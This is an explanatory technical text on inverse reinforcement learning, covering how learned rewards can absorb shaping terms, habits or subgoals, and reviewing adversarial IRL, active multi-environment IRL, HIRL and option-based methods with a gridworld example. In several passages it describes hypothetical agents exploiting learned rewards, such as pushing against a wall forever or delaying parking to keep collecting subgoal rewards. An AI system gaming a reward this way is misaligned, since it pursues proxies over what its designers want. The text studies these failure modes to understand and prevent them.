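Suppose that D has a potential of 4.20 and there is no discounting. On the original map, stepping right from (1,3) into D earns an extra 4.20, and leaving D loses it again. If a wall then blocks D, a walker that tries to enter stays at (1,3), but the learned reward still gives it the extra 4.20. Because the walker never enters D, it never loses this bonus, and each push against the wall nets 3.20. A machine with this reward therefore walks to (1,3) and pushes against the wall forever. A shaping term computed from the real next state would add nothing for staying put.

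*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives an example with three states. From a central state, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. Returning from A earns 1 and returning from B loses 1, so the agent should keep choosing a. A reward of +1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b, with nothing for returning, produces the same behaviour. If the two actions then swap destinations, an agent with the second reward keeps choosing a, which now leads to B, and loses 1 under the first reward on each round trip.

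Cao and colleagues show how much freedom a learner has to end up with such a reward when the agent, like a Boltzmann-rational walker, takes every action with positive probability. For any such policy and any choice of state values, exactly one reward r(s, a) produces both. On a map with eight cells and four actions, a reward has 32 numbers. The policy puts 24 independent constraints on them, which leaves one free number per cell.

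One choice is to set all the values to zero. The reward for an action is then the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it. For the walker at the start, this means −0.11 for stepping down and −2.30 for stepping up, wherever the goal is. This reward describes the demonstrator's habits on the old map and contains no separate information about what the demonstrator wants.

The problem is worse if rewards may also depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics change in even one state, some rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can be as far apart as possible by their measure in the new environment. The earlier door opens on half of all pushes, so an extra reward of 1,000 for success and −1,000 for failure cancels out on average. If the new door opens 51% of the time, each push is worth an extra 20 on average.

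A learner that prefers small rewards would also avoid this example, but a close match between the old and new maps is not a guarantee by itself.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues proposed to exclude shaping by restricting what the learner can express. Their method, adversarial IRL, trains two models against each other. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's moves from those of a policy in training, and the policy learns to make its moves harder to tell apart. The classifier scores each move with

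f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h can absorb any shaping, and g depends only on the current state. After training, the user keeps g as the reward and discards h.

They prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, the demonstrator is optimal in the soft sense above, and the dynamics satisfy a further condition. Two state-only rewards that explain the same behaviour differ by a shaping term, which cannot depend on the action. All the states that can follow a given state must therefore have the same potential. If a chain of such comparisons connects every state to every other, the potential is the same everywhere and the shaping term is a constant.

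A walker that must move on every step across a grid does not meet this condition. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, each step takes the walker to a square of the other colour, so it never chooses between a white square and a black one. With γ = 0.9, adding a reward of 0.9 on every white square and −1 on every black one would leave its behaviour unchanged. On a new map where the walker may wait, it could collect the extra 0.9 repeatedly by standing still on a white square. Fu and colleagues note that letting the agent stay in place during the demonstrations is enough to satisfy the condition.

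They also state the converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Taken literally, this is too strong. A shaping term computed from the real next state also works under all dynamics, and the example behind their proof attaches the reward to actions instead. Skalse and Abate's more precise result is that two reward functions rank all possible distributions over trajectories in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping and multiplication by a positive constant.

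The restriction helped a great deal in experiments. In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going round the left side of a wall during training and the right side in the test. Only adversarial IRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The versions with rewards that depended on actions had learned to favour the old path, which was now blocked. In another task, a simulated four-legged robot had to run forwards after the experimenters had shrunk and disabled two of its legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied from the original robot.

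None of this removes a doorway bonus, because a reward for being at D depends only on the state. So does a one-off bonus, if the state records whether the walker has been to D before. The restriction allows these harmful bonuses but excludes the harmless version, which subtracts the bonus when the walker leaves D. To subtract it, the learner would need a term for moving between states, and the user discards that part of the score.

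The theorem doesn't cover our demonstrator, which is not optimal for the true reward. Fu and colleagues' experiments didn't test one like it either, because their demonstrators were trained on the true reward and chose single actions.

Venuto, Chakravorty and colleagues (2020) extended adversarial IRL to options in *oIRL*. Their learner estimates which option the demonstrator is following and gives each option its own reward, again meant to be independent of the dynamics. They report better results on several tasks with changed environments. This corrects the assumption of flat planning but may not correct the error about D. The agent chooses among options using a total that includes each option's own reward. If the reward for "go to D" favours D, a machine that adopts these rewards still has a reason to go there.

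### Demonstrations on several maps

Another way to remove shaping is to watch the same demonstrator on more than one map. The numbers the learner is free to choose differ between maps, and the true reward has to fit the behavior on all of them. In the walled-off door example, a single walk from (1,3) is enough, because under the shaped reward the walker would push against the wall, and the actual walker doesn't.

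Cao and colleagues show that behavior in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. Behavior under two discount factors in the same environment can also determine it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for this case and for pairs and triples of environments. For instance, watching one walker with γ = 0.9 and another with γ = 0.95 would show whether the earlier potential of −100 on D is part of their reward.

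Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it matters which maps the learner uses. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner pick a map from a fixed list in each round and then see the demonstrator walk through it one or more times. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues measure how informative a map is by how much the demonstrator's behaviour there would change if the reward changed. Shaping terms and rewards in unreachable places don't affect behaviour, so a map provides no information about them.

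The learner starts with a warm-up in which it goes through all the maps in turn. Once its estimate is good enough to judge which maps are informative, it picks the one that would add most to what it already knows. For n rounds with m walks each, Villin and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the loss on the worst map in the list is at most proportional to

d* × d_U / (nm)

Here d_U is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the maps can together reveal, and d* reflects how noisy the walks are compared with the information in them. The number of maps affects only the length of the warm-up. For a learner that keeps cycling through the maps, the same analysis gives a bound that grows with the number of maps. On a map outside the list, the learner can lose more because of aspects of the reward that none of the listed maps reveal, and more walks on the listed maps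 don't reduce that loss.

One test used 100 random mazes, each with 49 cells and three possible goals. The learner that chose its mazes did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. This appears to be the basis of the paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations. However, that learner skipped the warm-up that the guarantee requires. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

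Choosing maps helped less in other tests. When all the environments on the list gave the same information, choosing between them made no difference. When they differed in irregular ways, the worst loss across 1,000 new environments was 0.126 for the learner without a warm-up, 0.136 for the learner with one, 0.196 for taking the environments in turn and 0.244 for staying with a single environment. All the tests used small simulated environments and demonstrators that followed the learner's model exactly.

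### A demonstrator who keeps the same door

Varied maps remove the ambiguity between rewards, but the demonstrator with the familiar doorway poses a different problem. Suppose it goes through D on 90% of its walks, wherever it starts, and the learner has already fitted a bonus of 4.20 to walks from (1,2). The learner can now choose the starting cell, which Villin and colleagues count as a change of environment. For a single one-off bonus on a deterministic map, with β = 1, their measure of information is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted share of walks through D.

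| Start | Steps through D | Steps the other way | Predicted share through D | Information per walk | Bonus that would fit 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3) | 4 | 4 | 99% | 0.01 | 2.20 |
| (1,2) | 5 | 3 | 90% | 0.09 | 4.20 |
| (1,1) | 6 | 2 | 55% | 0.25 | 6.20 |

The learner would pick (1,1), where it is least sure what the demonstrator will do. This would be a sensible choice if the demonstrator really valued D at 4.20, because it would then go through D less often when the detour was longer. But the demonstrator in this example goes through D out of habit, however long the detour is, so it still takes that route on 90% of walks from (1,1). With equal numbers of walks from (1,2) and (1,1), the best bonus rises to 5.57, so actively choosing the map has made the false bonus larger.

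If the agent really liked the doorway, the fitted bonus in the last column would be the same from every start. Instead, because the agent is following a habit, the bonus rises by exactly as much as the detour lengthens. After ten walks from each of the three cells, the best single bonus is 5.10, and the observations are about 19 times as probable under a constant 90% habit as under that bonus. A learner can use this evidence only if it considers habits as an explanation, or at least checks how well its best reward fits.

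A more flexible learner can miss the clue. If it can put a one-off reward on every cell, it can add 4.20 to D and 1 to each cell in the left-hand column, which cancels the penalty for walking there. These rewards predict a share of exactly 90% from all three starts, so the learner fits several environments perfectly while being wrong about four cells. The upper limit on the loss rises from 4.20 to 7.20.

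In an appendix, Villin and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds when the demonstrator is imperfect, but with an additional error proportional to the reward the demonstrator loses. More demonstrations don't remove this error. If the demonstrator is only more or less noisy than the learner assumes, the lost reward grows at most with the square of the mismatch, so small errors about noise matter little.

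The result depends on the strong assumption that a single reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour on every map. "Close" means that the part of the difference between the two rewards that affects behaviour is at most 1/R, where R grows with the square of the walk length. With the settings used in the experiments, R is 202,000, so the two rewards must be almost identical. Even for five-step walks with β = 1, the limit is about 0.03. A false bonus of several points is far above this limit, so the appendix's result does not cover a demonstrator with a strong habit.

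*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a related result that does not require a common nearby reward. Its bound includes an added error of 2Kε, where K is the number of environments and ε is the most by which the demonstrator's return falls short of an optimal agent's under any reward the learner considers. More samples do not reduce ε either. For a walker that visits D on 90% of its walks, when an agent without the habit would visit it on 12%, ε is large if the learner considers large rewards on D. The bound also weakens with each additional map.

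The maps most likely to help are ones on which a habit and a liking lead to different behaviour. In the maze test, the learner often chose mazes in which all the goals were out of reach. The simulated demonstrator then moved at random, which showed that it had no preference among the cells it could reach. On the 3×3 grid, blocking both the near door and (3,2) would put the goal out of reach. The learner could then check whether the walker still goes to D, much as the experiment with the well-fed rats checked whether they still performed their action sequences. The test works only if the walker knows that the goal is out of reach. Otherwise the walker may set off for D out of habit, and the learner will again count the visit as evidence that the walker likes the doorway.

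## Robot learning methods that reward subgoals on purpose

Rewarding a subgoal can help when the aim is to teach a robot a task rather than to find out what a person wants. A robot rewarded only for parking a car has to park once by luck before it can learn from a success. If it is also rewarded for pulling up next to the space, it can learn that stage first. Several IRL methods therefore search demonstrations for subgoals and deliberately reward them. BIHRL, the hierarchical learner from the taxi experiment, instead kept subgoals out of the reward.

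### Splitting a demonstration into subgoals

A single reward function that explains a whole demonstration may have to be very complicated, even if each part of the demonstration has a simple explanation. Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) therefore divides the observed steps into groups and gives each group its own subgoal. *Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?* (2016) describes the reward for each group as positive at one location and zero everywhere else.

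The number of subgoals does not have to be known in advance. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the method divides the demonstration into groups of steps using a Chinese restaurant process, a prior closely related to the Dirichlet process in the warehouse study. The next step is more likely to join a larger group. Under the prior alone, with its one parameter set to 1, the tenth step has a 10% chance of starting a new group. The algorithm combines this prior with how well the step fits each subgoal.

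On the 3×3 grid, one walk goes from the start through D to the goal. From (1,3) onwards, every step lies on a shortest path to the goal, so a subgoal at the goal explains all of them. Only the first step, down from the start, is a poor move towards the goal. A second subgoal at (1,3), D or (3,3) would explain that step equally well. If the algorithm also sees walks from the other side of the block, D becomes the best candidate, because it is the only one of these cells that the walker approaches from both (1,3) and (3,3). This method therefore arrives at D from the same evidence that led a flat learner to put a bonus there.

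The flat learner's bonus of 4.20 estimated how much effort the walker would put in to visit D. In the subgoal method, the reward only has to be positive, and its size can be fixed in advance. It makes D the destination of one stretch of the walk but doesn't measure how D compares with the goal or with the penalty for a step.

Separate subgoals also help with tasks that end where they began. If a robot has to fetch a tool and bring it back, a single reward at the starting position gives it no incentive to leave. Michini and How report that their method handles such cyclic tasks, on which earlier algorithms would fail, and performs about as well as other IRL methods on simple examples.

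In large state spaces, working out how well each step fits each possible subgoal takes a lot of computation. *Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?* describes a method that compares the observed action with the action of an existing controller that heads for the candidate subgoal, which avoids solving a planning problem for every candidate.

The Chinese restaurant process depends on the number of steps in each group but not on the order of the steps. A designer who wants the robot to follow the subgoals as a plan therefore has to take the order of the subgoals from the demonstration and make the robot keep to it.

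### Rewards with a memory

*HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) builds the order of the subgoals into the reward. It first finds points where the demonstrator's way of moving changes, such as when a car stops driving forwards and starts to reverse. To find them, it fits a set of simple linear models of motion to short windows of each demonstration and marks a transition wherever the best-fitting model changes. It then groups transitions that happen in similar positions and at similar times across the demonstrations, and each group becomes a subgoal.

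The robot also gets a memory with one entry for each subgoal. Every entry starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the robot reaches that subgoal, provided that the entry before it is already 1. With k subgoals reached in order, the memory has only k + 1 possible contents, so it is much smaller than a record of everything the robot has done. Krishnan and colleagues add the entries to the features used in maximum-entropy IRL:

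P(demonstration) ∝ exp(Σ_t [θ_f · f(s_t, a_t) + θ_s · v_t])

Here f contains the ordinary features, v_t is the memory at step t, and θ_f and θ_s are the weights that the learner fits.

The main test was a simulation of parallel parking with unreliable steering. At each step, the steering angle had a 10% chance of changing by 5 degrees. The car had 200 steps to come to rest between two parked cars, within 15 degrees of the correct angle. From five demonstrations, the method found two subgoals, one for positioning the car and one for turning it to the correct angle before reversing.

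After 1,250 practice attempts, the car parked successfully 93% of the time. The baseline, apparently maximum-entropy IRL without subgoals, reached 60%, and a policy copied directly from the demonstrations reached 17%. According to the paper's abstract, the method needed 32% fewer steps than maximum-entropy IRL to reach 80% success.

The advantage was much larger when Krishnan and colleagues hid the car's speed from the learner. After 2,000 attempts, the method parked successfully 86% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the baseline. Pulling up and backing in can require different actions at similar positions, so no stationary policy can do both. The memory solves this problem, as it would for the walker that crosses (1,3) in two directions on its way to and from D.

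When the speed was visible, every approach parked at least 91% of the time at its best point in training, including ordinary reinforcement learning with no demonstrations, so subgoals mainly made learning faster. When the speed was hidden, maximum-entropy IRL peaked at 44% and the full method at 96%. A simpler version that found the segments but placed rewards at their ends instead of using IRL peaked at 93%. Most of the improvement therefore came from dividing the task into stages, not from the rewards that IRL inferred.

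The evidence on speed is less reliable. The same summary gives identical learning scores for parking and a gridworld, 514.113 for the full method and 299.556 for maximum-entropy IRL, which looks like a copying error.

Subgoals can also slow learning. In a maze with only one route to the exit, the method took 60% longer than ordinary IRL, because ordinary IRL had already revealed the whole path without subgoals.

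Krishnan and colleagues also tested the parking policies after randomly changing the environment. The policies learned with subgoals still worked well from new starting positions and, up to a point, when the parked cars were in different places. The researchers explain that the actions may change while the subgoals stay the same. This is a good reason to use subgoals when the changes are small, but none of the tested changes made a subgoal unnecessary.

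### Why the memory prevents repeated collection

A memory lets the designer give a reward when an entry changes from 0 to 1. The reward then works like the one-off bonus on the grid. Once the entry for D is 1, stepping off D and back on gives no further reward, so the walker goes on to the goal.

This works only if the walker is rewarded when the entry changes, not for as long as the entry holds its new value. Otherwise the walker could keep collecting the reward by staying away from the goal, just as a truck driver rewarded for having a package on board could keep collecting by not delivering it.

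HIRL's formula allows this problem because the memory entries are features that can affect the reward at every step. Suppose each completed subgoal adds 1 per step, and a car completes the two subgoals at steps 20 and 40. If it parks at step 60 and parking ends the attempt, it earns 60 from the subgoals. If it waits until step 200 to park, it earns 340. The high success rates suggest this did not happen in the parking test, and the fitted weights need not be positive. But remembering completed stages does not by itself stop a robot from waiting if it keeps earning rewards for those stages.

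### Rewards for each option

Later methods represent options explicitly. Some produce one reward function and others produce several, and their tests in new environments provide different kinds of evidence.

*Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Lee and Hwang, 2019) assumes that the demonstrator's options are already known. If the demonstrator is optimal, small changes to how it carries out an option, or to when it ends one, should not increase its expected reward. The method finds reward functions that meet this condition, then combines them so that changes to the demonstrator's behaviour would reduce the reward most sharply. It therefore uses both the demonstrator's actions and when the demonstrator ends an option as evidence about the reward.

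The method produces a separate reward function for each option. To compare it with other IRL methods, Hwang and colleagues combine these functions into one, weighting each option's reward by the probability that the demonstrator chooses that option in the current state.

The test of the merged reward used the four-room gridworld. The demonstrations led to a goal in the corner of the lower right room, and the new task moved the goal to a random cell in the same room. The agent still started in the upper left room. Learning was fastest when the reward was 80% inferred and 20% real, while a reward from maximum-entropy IRL did not help. These results appear only in graphs. The test shows that the inferred reward can speed up learning, but because the agent also received the real reward, it does not show that the inferred reward alone would lead to the new goal. The agent also still had to get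 from the upper left room to the lower right one, so the same doorways remained useful.

Venuto and colleagues' oIRL, the version of adversarial IRL with options, also learns one reward function per option. Its theoretical claim is stronger than a claim to have found useful subgoals. For each option ω, the learned reward is supposed to be

g_ω(s) = r*(s) + c_ω

where r* is the true reward and c_ω is a constant for that option.

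Adding a constant to the reward is harmless if it is the same for every option and the task never ends, but using different constants for different options can change what the agent does. Suppose the walker receives an extra c on each step while it follows "go to D" and nothing extra while it makes single moves. The trip through D then totals 2c − 5, and the direct route still totals −3, so the trip through D is better whenever c is above 1. If c is also below 2, stepping away from D and using the option to return loses reward, so the walker visits D once and goes on. The walker therefore makes the unnecessary detour even though each option's reward differs from the true reward only by a constant.

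Venuto and colleagues tested their method in mazes with moved openings and on a simulated four-legged robot with altered legs. The table shows some of the average scores, where higher is better.

| New environment | Adversarial IRL without options | oIRL, 2 options | oIRL, 4 options | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in a row of lava moved to the side | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
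| Blockade in a maze moved | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Walking with longer legs | −11.6 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 142.9 |
| Walking with one shortened leg | 134.3 | 122.6 | 167.1 | 335.4 |
| Pushing a block aside with longer legs | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Options usually helped, most of all in the block-pushing task, where the robot has to go to the left of a block, push it to the right and then walk to the target. On the robot with a shortened leg, the version with two options did worse than the version with none. All the scores were well below those of an agent trained on the true reward.

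However, these results provide little evidence about the inferred rewards. Venuto and colleagues took the policy trained in the original environment and ran it unchanged in the new one, so their results show that behaviour learned with options often transfers better. To test the reward, they would have had to train a new agent on it in the changed environment, as Fu and colleagues did in their earlier experiments with adversarial IRL.

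*Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, 2022) describes a method that learns one reward function for the whole task, but the reward depends on the previous and new options as well as the state and action. The method alternates between guessing which options the demonstrator used and updating the reward and policy to fit those guesses. It also encourages a clear connection between the choice of option and the behaviour that follows, so that the options don't all become the same.

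In a block-pushing task, the method scored 113.9 with the term that encourages this connection and 81.6 without it, while the demonstrator scored 116.0. The method scored above the demonstrator in one of two walking tasks and below it in the other. Each result comes from three training runs. Chen and colleagues' main results do not include a test in a changed environment, so they show successful imitation but not whether the reward would still be useful elsewhere.

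A reward function that depends on the option can also record a habit. If the demonstrator often starts "go to D", the function can reward starting that option whether or not the trip is useful. None of the three methods was tested on a demonstrator with such a habit. Most of the demonstrators were agents that had learned to perform the tasks well, so their subgoals were generally useful.

### A 2025 successor

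In *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025), Willibald and Lee again assign one subgoal to each segment. They teach robot arms tasks that require controlled force, such as gripping a box and locking it in place. Their method groups steps that lead to the same subgoal and have similar sensor readings, such as contact forces. It learns from as few as three demonstrations.

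As in Michini and How's method, the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a segment's subgoal. The newer method doesn't judge each action separately, however. It also considers the rest of the demonstrated path to the candidate subgoal and compares it with the best possible path:

score = value of the demonstrated path / value of the best path

With a discount factor of γ, a path that takes k extra steps scores γ^k. On the grid with γ = 0.9, the walk through D scores 1 as a way to reach D but 0.81 as a way to reach the goal, because it takes two extra steps. The lower score shows that the walker did not head straight for the goal. But the walk also scores 1 as a way to reach (1,3), (3,3) and (3,2), so one walk is not enough to tell whether D or one of those cells was the subgoal.

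The method arranges the segments in a task graph, which specifies which skill can follow which. When the robot reaches a subgoal, it moves on to the next skill. Like HIRL's memory, the graph keeps track of the robot's progress when sensor readings alone can't show it. Willibald and Lee report that their segmentation and error detection outperform earlier methods on force-based tasks with two robotic systems. This makes the method a more capable successor for learning such tasks, but it does not attempt to recover a person's values.

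### An instruction or a value

Suppose a cook always heats the oven before baking bread. A robot that learns to bake from this cook could be given a reward for heating the oven, once per loaf and only at the right stage. The reward guides the robot through the task and applies only while it is baking. Someone who mistook this reward for one of the cook's values would conclude that the cook wants a hot oven for its own sake. A robot that acted on this conclusion might heat the oven when nobody was baking, or delay dinner to keep it hot.

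Rewarding subgoals is fairly safe if the robot's designers reward each one once, in order, and only in the task for which the demonstrator used it. It becomes dangerous if they add the subgoals to a general model of what the demonstrator wants, because the robot may then pursue them in other tasks or give up things the demonstrator does value to achieve them.

HIRL's model defines success as reaching all the subgoals in sequence, which makes the first interpretation explicit. Michini and How go further and present IRL as a way to understand a demonstrator's motivation. Their method can identify where the demonstrator seems to be heading, but a positive reward at that location doesn't show that the demonstrator would want to be there except as a step toward a further goal.

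Even a correct instruction can become pointless. If the goal on the grid moves to (1,1), a robot that has to visit D first makes the same needless detour as a machine with the one-off bonus. The robot's memory contains a 0 for D, which records that it hasn't been there yet but not whether the visit still serves a purpose.

A strict order can make matters worse. If someone walls off D, a walker with an ordinary one-off bonus takes the direct route and loses nothing. A robot with HIRL's memory can also walk to the goal, but the entry for the goal never changes to 1 because the entry for D is still 0, so the robot can't complete the task under that definition of success. The same rule is useful when the earlier step is necessary, as with a taxi, which should not be credited with a delivery if it reaches the destination without picking up its passenger.

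To tell these cases apart, the robot needs to know what the task is for. If the designers know the terminal reward, they can use subgoal rewards to speed up learning and subtract them when the robot reaches the goal, as in the potential-based version of the one-off bonus. The robot is then free to skip D when D no longer helps. But a method that produces a list of subgoals doesn't provide the terminal reward separately. The goal and D both appear as places with a positive reward, and reaching the goal last doesn't prove that only the goal matters.

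If Willibald and Lee's robot detects an anomaly and has no suitable skill for it, a person demonstrates what to do, and the method adds the new skills to the task graph. Someone could use this to show the robot a way around a blocked subgoal. An unnecessary subgoal is harder to catch, because the robot can still reach it and the sensor readings may look normal. The robot would then keep making the detour until a person noticed and showed it a shorter way.
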